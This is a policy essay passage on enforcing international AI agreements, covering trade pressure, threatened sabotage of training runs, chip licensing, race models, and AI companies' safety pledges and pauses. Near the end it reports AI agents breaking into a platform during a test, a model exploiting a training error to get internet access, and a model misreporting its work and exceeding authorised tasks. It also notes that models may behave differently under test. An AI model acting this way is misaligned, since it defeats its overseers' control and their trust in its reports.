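| Limits built into chips | Everyone who buys the chips | Almost immediate once installed | A new licence restores service | Low if both sides trust the design |

A country can resume development without new equipment or anyone else's permission, but doing so may help the country that cheated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. If the United States responded to a Chinese breach by resuming development, Chinese companies would again have a leader to copy.

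In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume from a worse position. He prefers pacing, in which governments adjust the speed of development. Under a pacing agreement, governments could respond to a small breach by speeding up slightly, and a threat to do that is more credible than a threat to start racing at full speed.

### Trade pressure that both sides feel

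Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China into a mutual pacing deal. A government could use the same threat to keep China in the deal afterwards. Trade restrictions can be mild or severe, so a country could tighten them as evidence of cheating grew and loosen them if the suspicion proved wrong.

Restrictions on compute can hurt a cheater quite quickly. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that Chinese companies get two-fifths of their AI compute by renting chips in the cloud, and an American rule of November 2026 limits that rental. But if research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumed, losing all of that rented compute would slow Chinese research by only about 23%. That would be painful, but it would not stop a breakout. The rule may also let China rent chips inside the United States, so some of the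 work could move from data centers in Malaysia to ones in Virginia.

Deciding to act took much longer. Bessent pushed for action for months while other advisers resisted, and the delay gave China time to get American chips by indirect routes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes a standoff between Congress, the White House and the chip industry over the controls. A treaty could shorten such delays by listing the penalties in advance.

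China can also punish America. It controls about 70% of the world's supply of rare earths, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, and American companies need these minerals for missiles and drones. The American AI boom also depends on data-centre components from China, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution notes in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Trump backed down from his 2025 trade war after China retaliated, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. When Washington later threatened sanctions on Chinese AI companies, Beijing promised "all necessary measures", according to Semafor's *China warns US against AI sanctions*.

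The United States reversed its ban on Nvidia's H20 chip while under that pressure. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with American export rules, but the government banned it in April 2025. A few months later, the government allowed it again in return for 15% of the revenue, as Just Security describes. Rhodium Group read the reversal partly as an admission that China's pressure worked. So governments can undo chip restrictions after a false alarm, but China may also expect them to undo justified ones.

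Customers cut off by one restriction do not always come back, which can leave less trade for the next restriction to stop. Nvidia, its American rival AMD and other foreign suppliers had 34% of China's AI server market in 2025, and analysts expected their share to fall to 21% in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

A threat to withhold chips also works only if China would get them by complying, because controls that apply either way give it no reason to comply. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, contrasts strict enforcement of the controls with using them as leverage. If Washington wants to use chips to enforce an AI agreement, it will have to let China buy some, which many supporters of the controls would hate.

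### Threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals disable the project. They might begin by spying, then use insiders or hackers to covertly degrade a training run, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missiles and wider hostilities would come last.

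Hendrycks and colleagues think the consequences of cheating are already credible by default, because large AI projects are hard to defend. Building a data centre underground can take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They also think states will break any moratorium not backed by the threat of force.

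An attack may only delay the target. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, probably wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran kept enriching uranium. An AI developer can also keep copies of its model elsewhere, and saboteurs cannot attack a data centre they have not found.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence is stable only if each side can see the other's projects and sabotage them. If one government improved its cyber defences, its rival might be able to sabotage its projects only with missiles, a situation Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable. Better security against theft could therefore make war more likely.

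Hendrycks and colleagues value covert attacks because training runs often fail on their own, so sabotage can pass for an accident. But a government that thinks its run failed by accident will not learn that it was punished, and will probably try again. If it does suspect sabotage, it may blame the wrong country or retaliate for an ordinary software bug.

False alarms are also inherent in the scheme, because a rival may attack any project it considers too dangerous, whatever the project's real purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues propose agreed steps of escalation, inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and building data centres far from cities. These precautions are sensible, but the first two need much the same cooperation as a treaty. Sabotage looks more useful as a last resort to back up inspections than as a replacement for them.

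### Chips that enforce the rules

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove what the chip had been doing and, in some versions, refuse work that broke agreed rules. If the chip also needed a licence that expired every few weeks, the other parties could stop a cheat's chips by not renewing their licences. An owner cut off by mistake would lose some work but could resume once the other parties issued a new licence.

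That power is also why a government might refuse the chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could use a hidden flaw in the licensing system to restrict the other bloc's chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which the company denied installing. The two blocs could design the system together, or each could supply a processor and the chip would work only when both processors authorized it. But an accidental fault in either processor could then shut down the chip.

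Governments would also have to guard against tampering in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and testing one finished device in a thousand. If a cheat slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one, which would be enough to deter B in the original inspection game. But stealing a powerful model might take only one altered chip, which this check would have only a 0.1% chance of finding.

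Chips made before the agreement would lack the new processor, so governments would have to register or retire them. Aarne and Petrie also assume that countries can deter tampering through retaliation. Built-in limits would make many small breaches harder, but someone would still have to punish a country that removed the limits.

### Rewards that can stop, and the way out

Rewards can partly replace punishment, because a cheat risks losing them. Suppose A gives B access to advanced AI models, worth 1 a period, as long as B seems to comply. Compliance is now worth 4 to B. Undetected cheating is worth 6, because B keeps the access, and detected cheating is still worth 1. B gains 2 by getting away with cheating and loses 3 if A catches it, so the required chance of detection falls from 50% to 40%. If B thinks there is only an even chance that A will provide the access, the required chance is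 44%, and if B doesn't believe A will provide it at all, it is 50% again.

B has reason to doubt a promise of shared access. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* recounts that Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on a Tuesday in June 2026 and that it was offline by Friday, after a private letter from the Commerce Department restricted foreign access. The letter came even though nobody had accused another country of breaking a treaty. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes both governments as already restricting access to their best models, partly because each fears the other will use them for attacks.

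Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for a promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two nuclear power reactors. The oil often arrived late and the reactors fell years behind schedule. After the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, the oil shipments stopped, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. North Korea had cheated, but it could also say that the other side had not delivered what it promised.

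If A handed over a model's weights, B would no longer have to worry about losing access, but A could not take them back if B cheated. As a compromise, a neutral body could control access, keeping the service running through ordinary disputes and stopping it only after finding a breach.

Exit clauses involve a similar compromise. A government will join more readily if it can leave when the danger proves smaller than it feared or the other side cheats. An easy exit also lowers the stakes of the bargaining Fearon describes. But penalties for cheating do little good if a cheat can escape them by withdrawing. The INF Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, and a similar rule for AI would give other countries time to prepare, as long as the limits stayed in force until the notice period ended.

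Penalizing withdrawal can lead a country to cheat secretly instead of leaving openly. Suppose a new leader in B dislikes the cap, so that complying is worth 0.5 to B, while leaving and racing openly is worth 1. With a 60% chance of detection and a penalty of 3, cheating is worth 0.8, so B leaves. If leaving brings the same penalty of 3, it is worth −2, so B stays in and cheats. To make B comply, inspectors would need at least a 64% chance of catching it.

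## Why developers cut safeguards when speed pays

A company can obey a cap on training and still rush its safety tests to release a model before a rival does. Game theorists have worked out how much safety developers might give up under this pressure. Two studies published in the summer of 2026 put people, and then language models, in a simple version of this race.

### How a lead turns into a safety level

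In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

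A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds an AI that works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds an AI that works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, the loss it feels when a rival wins. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For a company, the loss may just be lost profit.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − D, which would be worth about s − D to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking pays when

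s − D > s(1 − e), which reduces to s > D/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If it chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. The follower's expected payoff would then be almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win. The leader therefore skimps on safety even though it is ahead and would lose everything in a disaster. At this level of enmity, it would take every precaution only if its lead were at least 0.5.

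### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table shows the results of their formulas for capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Enmity | Teams | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
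| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all these cases, but they can make it safer when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. For example, if capabilities range up to 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

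The race is safest when no team knows even its own capability. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, can tell when cutting corners would help. This is a problem for an international agreement, because inspections reveal capabilities. But information about rivals can also reduce the danger. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, making capabilities public lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, because some leaders learn that they are far enough ahead to be careful.

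The model is also one-shot. Each team sets its safety level once, so it cannot reward a rival's caution or respond to its haste. In a repeated game, a team could hold back as long as its rivals did, but it would need information about them to do so. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

The model is deliberately simplified. It assumes that all teams feel the same enmity toward each other, losing teams do no damage, and no team's capability changes during the race. It also has no regulators or customers who might punish a careless winner. It is more useful for showing whether a factor raises or lowers risk than for estimating the risk from a real company.

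### When the better team can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model of two states racing for a dangerous military technology, a state whose score is k higher than its rival's wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−mk)).

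The number m measures how strongly the scores determine who wins the race. When m is 0, each state is equally likely to win, and when m is very large, the state with the higher score almost always wins. The table uses the paper's payoffs for two states with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, when neither state knows its own capability or the other's.

| Decisiveness m | Chance that a score 0.2 higher wins | Disaster risk |
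|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0% |
| 5 | 73% | 31% |
| 10 | 88% | 42% |
| No luck at all | 100% | 50% |

A state gains less from cutting corners when luck can easily cancel the advantage it brings. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. If Chinese developers can stay about six months behind American ones by copying them, the AI race may be less decisive than the US government fears, and there is less reason to hurry.

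Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information about capabilities is, on balance, less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart, or drastically cut safety if they are close. The paper cites the Manhattan Project, which was driven partly by fear of a German bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

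The race is also more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's. Each state bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so both are tempted to free-ride.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

Better safety research can also tempt a state to deploy something more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states whose technical knowledge grows unpredictably. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a powerful but risky version of a technology, or deploy a weaker, safer one.

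For example, suppose a state can build a careful version of an AI system with a 10% risk of disaster or a powerful version with a 40% risk. If there is no disaster, the state wins half the time with the careful version and 80% of the time with the powerful one. Winning is worth 1, a rival's victory 0.5 and a disaster 0. Without a disaster, the careful version is worth 0.75 on average and the powerful one 0.9. Including the risk of disaster lowers these values to 0.675 and 0.54, so the state chooses the careful version.

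Now suppose researchers cut the powerful version's risk to 20%. That version is then worth 0.72, so the state switches to it, and the risk of disaster doubles from 10% to 20%. The research lowers the risk of disaster only if it brings the powerful version's risk below 10%.

Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It is less of a problem between bitter enemies, because they are already taking the bigger risk. If a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, the powerful version is the better choice from the start (0.48 against 0.45), and the same research cuts the risk from 40% to 20%. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, faster safety research made restraint easier. It could make restraint harder if developers responded to each safety improvement by releasing something more powerful.

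Stafford and colleagues also find that a bigger lead does not always make the race safer, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it does. A state very far behind has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners, so it holds back. The danger comes from a capable state that is somewhat behind and badly wants to stop its rival, because cutting corners gives it a real chance of winning. The leader may then take more risks too. If the two are hostile enough, the shared risk can fall when the follower catches up.

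### Copying whoever did best

In evolutionary game theory, players try different strategies and tend to copy others who earn more, so they do not have to work out the best strategy themselves. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) use this approach in *To regulate or not* to ask when regulation would help.

In one model of an AI race, developers compete in pairs for a final prize B, which they split if they finish together. A developer that works safely needs W rounds to finish. Unsafe work is s times as fast and avoids the cost of precautions, but a developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains.

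When the race is short, the prize matters far more than any income along the way. Two safe developers then average B/(2W) each per round. Two unsafe developers finish sooner but may lose everything, so they average (1 − p)sB/(2W). Both do better by working safely when

p > 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, averaging (1 − p)sB/W, and the safe one gets almost nothing. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, safe work earns more only when

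B/(2W) > (1 − p)(sB/W + sB/(2W)), which reduces to p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers cut corners even though they would all do better if nobody did, so regulation helps. Above 78%, they work safely without regulation. Below 33%, they cut corners and are better off for it, so Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm. If unsafe work were twice as fast, regulation would help between 50% and 83%.

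When the prize is far away, the income earned in each round matters more, and developers can lose income by being too careful. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) sets out the payoffs in full. With its standard values, if a regulator exposes unsafe work half the time and the risk of a setback is 10%, two unsafe developers would average 1.35 a round and two safe ones only 1. Developers still tend to settle on safe work, because a safe developer gets the whole market whenever the regulator exposes its rival. Han and colleagues suggest that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

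That advice depends on defining welfare as the developers' average payoff, as the model does. Han and colleagues get similar results when a setback also hurts the other developers, but it can also hurt people outside the race. Counting those people's losses would lower the 33% threshold but not the 78% one, so regulation would help over a wider range.

Cimpeanu and colleagues find that unsafe work becomes much less common, and regulation less necessary, when some developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. They suggest that regulators could concentrate on a small number of influential developers and let the rest follow. That would suit frontier AI, where a few companies lead development, as long as smaller developers copied their safeguards as well as their models.

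### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas on people. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice.

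Safe development moved a player's company forward 1 step, and unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps. If both players chose safe development, each earned 1 unit. If both chose unsafe development, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

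The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and the actual risk was that maximum times the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option. For example, a winner who had chosen it in six of nine rounds, with a maximum of 60%, had a 40% chance of losing everything.

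The table shows what players could expect to earn if they made the same choice in every round. The last column shows what people actually did after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56% |

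In the 10% group, unsafe development earned a player more whatever the other player did. In the other two groups, the choice between always safe and always unsafe was a stag hunt, so a player who trusted the other to choose safe should have done the same. Players reacted much less to the risk than these payoffs would suggest.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would act more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a separate gambling task would show who took risks in the race. Neither prediction held. The 60% and 90% groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations.

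The 10% group chose the unsafe option more often than the other groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics and accounted for paired players influencing each other.

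The opponent's last move was a better predictor of what players did. Among players who had just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe to about 65%.

When both players had just chosen safe, being one step behind also raised a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a third, for example from a 50% chance to 57%. But this result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe again than those who were behind.

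Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against reading the patterns as cause and effect. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that people match a rival's corner-cutting, but only tentative evidence that falling behind leads people to cut corners, despite the paper's title.

The setback fell only on the player who took the risk. When that risk was 90%, the best reply to an unsafe opponent was to stay half a step behind, collect the income from each round and let the other player take the risk. Coming second would not protect a developer from a disaster that harmed everyone. The players also could not talk, sign an agreement or call in a regulator, and they had no board or voters to answer to. So the experiment can show that corner-cutting can spread among people with no special taste for risk, but not how often a company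 or a government would cut corners.

### Language models in the same race

In August, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* on language models playing the same game. The payoffs and maximum risks were unchanged, progress was 1.0 or 1.5 steps a round, and nine rounds were expected. Copies of the same model played against each other, and the researchers compared 60 playing records from each of seven models with those of the human participants.

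| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The difference is larger than the averages suggest. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the records and found 11 common patterns of play. People showed all 11, while every Claude Opus 5 record fell into one of two. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, while GPT-5-nano chose it between 12% and 15% of the time at every risk level.

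Instructions affected the models' choices far more than personal attitudes to risk affected people's. In the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's choices in the gambling task had almost no connection with how they played.

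The choices of the seven models in the comparison may reflect misunderstandings of the game rather than strategy. In a separate test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required it to update the state of the race and 17% of those that required it to calculate expected payoffs. Its choices also depended on which of two meaningless letters stood for the safe option. Pham and colleagues did not give the seven models this test.

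The researchers also tried races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, without the steady increase one would expect from Armstrong and colleagues' model. This is a weak test, however, because the payoffs also changed with the number of companies.

All of this is weak evidence of how states or firms would behave. A government that used language models to simulate a rival could get a different forecast by switching models or changing one sentence of the instructions.

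### What would make safety pay

In the models, several changes could make developers more careful. The table starts from the earlier race with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. The first three rows use Armstrong and colleagues' formula, and the last two add a payment or a fine to the follower's calculation.

| Change | Leader's safety level | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 60% |
| The lead doubles to 0.4 | 0.80 | 20% |
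| Enmity halves to 0.25 | 0.80 | 20% |
| The winner gives the loser a tenth of the prize | 0.60 | 40% |
| The winner pays a fine of up to 0.2, depending on how much safety it skipped | 0.63 | 37% |

Doubling the lead and halving the enmity have the same effect, but one policy can change both at once. If American chip controls doubled the lead and also doubled China's enmity, the safety level would stay at 0.4. If the controls left China behind but still capable, China could become the kind of hostile follower that Stafford and colleagues worry about.

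Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and merging teams into joint projects. Merging would also leave fewer competitors. When capabilities are public and enmity is 0.5, going from five teams to two would cut the average risk in their model from 67% to 42%.

Sharing the prize works because the follower has less to gain by overtaking. In the example, giving the loser a sixth of the prize would be enough to make the leader completely safe. The promise would have to be believable, which was also the difficulty with Tan's proposal to guarantee the loser a share. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain that the two sides might keep without outside enforcement, in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader would have to choose those discoveries well, because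 any that helped the follower catch up would shrink the lead that lets the leader be careful.

Penalties have to be large compared with the prize. In Han and colleagues' short race, a regulator that exposes unsafe work takes away only that round's income. With their standard values, that income is at most 4, while an unsafe developer racing against a safe one gains 150 a round from the final prize if it avoids a setback. The regulator would do better to withhold the prize. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and carries a 50% risk of a setback, developers will settle on safety once the regulator denies the prize to more than about 56% of the unsafe winners that avoid a setback.

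A rule that kept untested models off the market could remove a developer's reason to hurry. But one country can close only its own market, so a developer that expects to make most of its money abroad would still have that reason.

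## What firms have done with their safety promises

Governments would sign an agreement on AI, but companies would do most of the work of complying, because they own most of the chips and employ most of the researchers. Each government would have to want to keep the agreement and also make its own companies comply, even when their lapses would benefit it.

Suppose a company will obey a cap if it faces at least a 50% chance of punishment for breaking it. Foreign inspectors have a 20% chance of finding a breach. The company's own government finds 80% of breaches and punishes half of those. If the two work independently, the company faces a 52% chance of punishment, so it obeys. If its government stops punishing, the chance falls to 20%, even though the treaty and the foreign inspections haven't changed. A government can also avoid learning of breaches by cutting its regulator's budget, and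 other countries would struggle to tell that from ordinary incompetence.

### Passing the test and breaking the rule

Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. During a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

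European law had banned such software since 2007, but no EU government found it. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that member states had failed in their duty to enforce the ban. Germany had a lot to lose by looking for violations, since Volkswagen was one of its largest employers and the state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of the voting shares. The cheating was discovered in the United States, after researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. American regulators investigated why the results differed from laboratory tests, and the affair eventually cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

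An AI developer could do something similar by giving evaluators a model with all its safeguards on and using a less restricted version internally. Even if the developer is honest, a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies how humans might lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the test settings. Watching how a company trains and uses its models day to day would be the equivalent of driving the car on the road, but it needs far more access.

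### Scoring the promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test models, protect their weights from theft and report what the models could do. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They checked whether each company's own public documents, available by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what each indicator described.

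OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies had not agreed to publish most of this information, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff, and some of the other companies hardly develop models. But the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders could not tell whether a company that disclosed nothing had complied.

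The scores also don't account for what the companies would have done without the promises. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the study, raised this problem in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024). Downs and colleagues made the same objection to high rates of treaty compliance.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies that already had one and another 13 that had promised to publish one by February 2025. When Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), only 12 companies had one, so at least five of the 13 had not yet kept the promise.

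Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, Cohere lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. These standards are demanding for such a young industry, but a company that copied its peers' best practices would have scored 54%. The study rates only the written frameworks, so a company could score well and still ignore its own. The frameworks were often worded so vaguely that an outsider could not have told whether a company had kept its commitments.

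### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

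A conditional policy is more fragile among several developers than between two, because any one of them can trigger the exception. If five rivals are each independently 90% likely to keep adequate safeguards, the chance that all five will is only 59%. The condition that a developer stay more protective than the careless rival limits the damage only if that rival has some safeguards to start with.

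According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February and dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and some outside review. The July 2026 version still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

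Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company also argued that it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

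The argument is reasonable for a single company, but every developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can make it, and if they all do, nobody stops. Competition is also strongest when a pause would set a company back the most, which is when a pledge to pause is supposed to matter.

Critics were more worried about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks how far the company broke its promises. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the changes, thinks specific commitments were the wrong strategy and prefers aspirational goals. Readers of the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether such pledges were ever meant to bind a company acting alone. One noted that an earlier essay promised delay "if needed" with no exception for rivals. But the same essay warned that responsible developers might hold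 back while others rushed forward.

Anthropic had made such a change before. In its 2023 policy, the company promised to define its fourth safety level, including warning signs to test for, before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without those detailed warning signs, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth level.

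A company can have good reasons to revise a policy it wrote when it knew much less. But if it can revise a promise whenever keeping it becomes a burden, rivals have little reason to rely on it. The outside review that partly replaced the pledge has at least produced public criticism. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This finding did not require Anthropic to stop anything.

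### The pauses of 2026

The same companies did hold back later in the year, at some disadvantage to themselves. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI also had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. In September another of its models exploited a configuration error during training to get limited internet access.

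| What the company stopped | How long |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release, summer | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models, September | 11 days |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Cancelled |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and its riskier training environments, summer | Several weeks for the training environments |

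Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the restrictions caused significant expense and delay to OpenAI's research, and new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold for more than two weeks. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* says that Anthropic imposed new requirements on outside testers before it let them continue.

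OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, while American developers were thought to lead Chinese ones by six or seven months. The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

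OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI shelved Astra, so developers do not always cut corners when a rival moves.

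Fear of a shared disaster could explain this restraint, but so could more ordinary motives. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Florida's attorney general was suing OpenAI and had asked a court to stop it deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week. OpenAI eventually told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue or stop being a customer. Customers would also dislike a model that misreports its work, so shelving this one may have been good business. OpenAI plans to train the underlying model further and use it in later versions.

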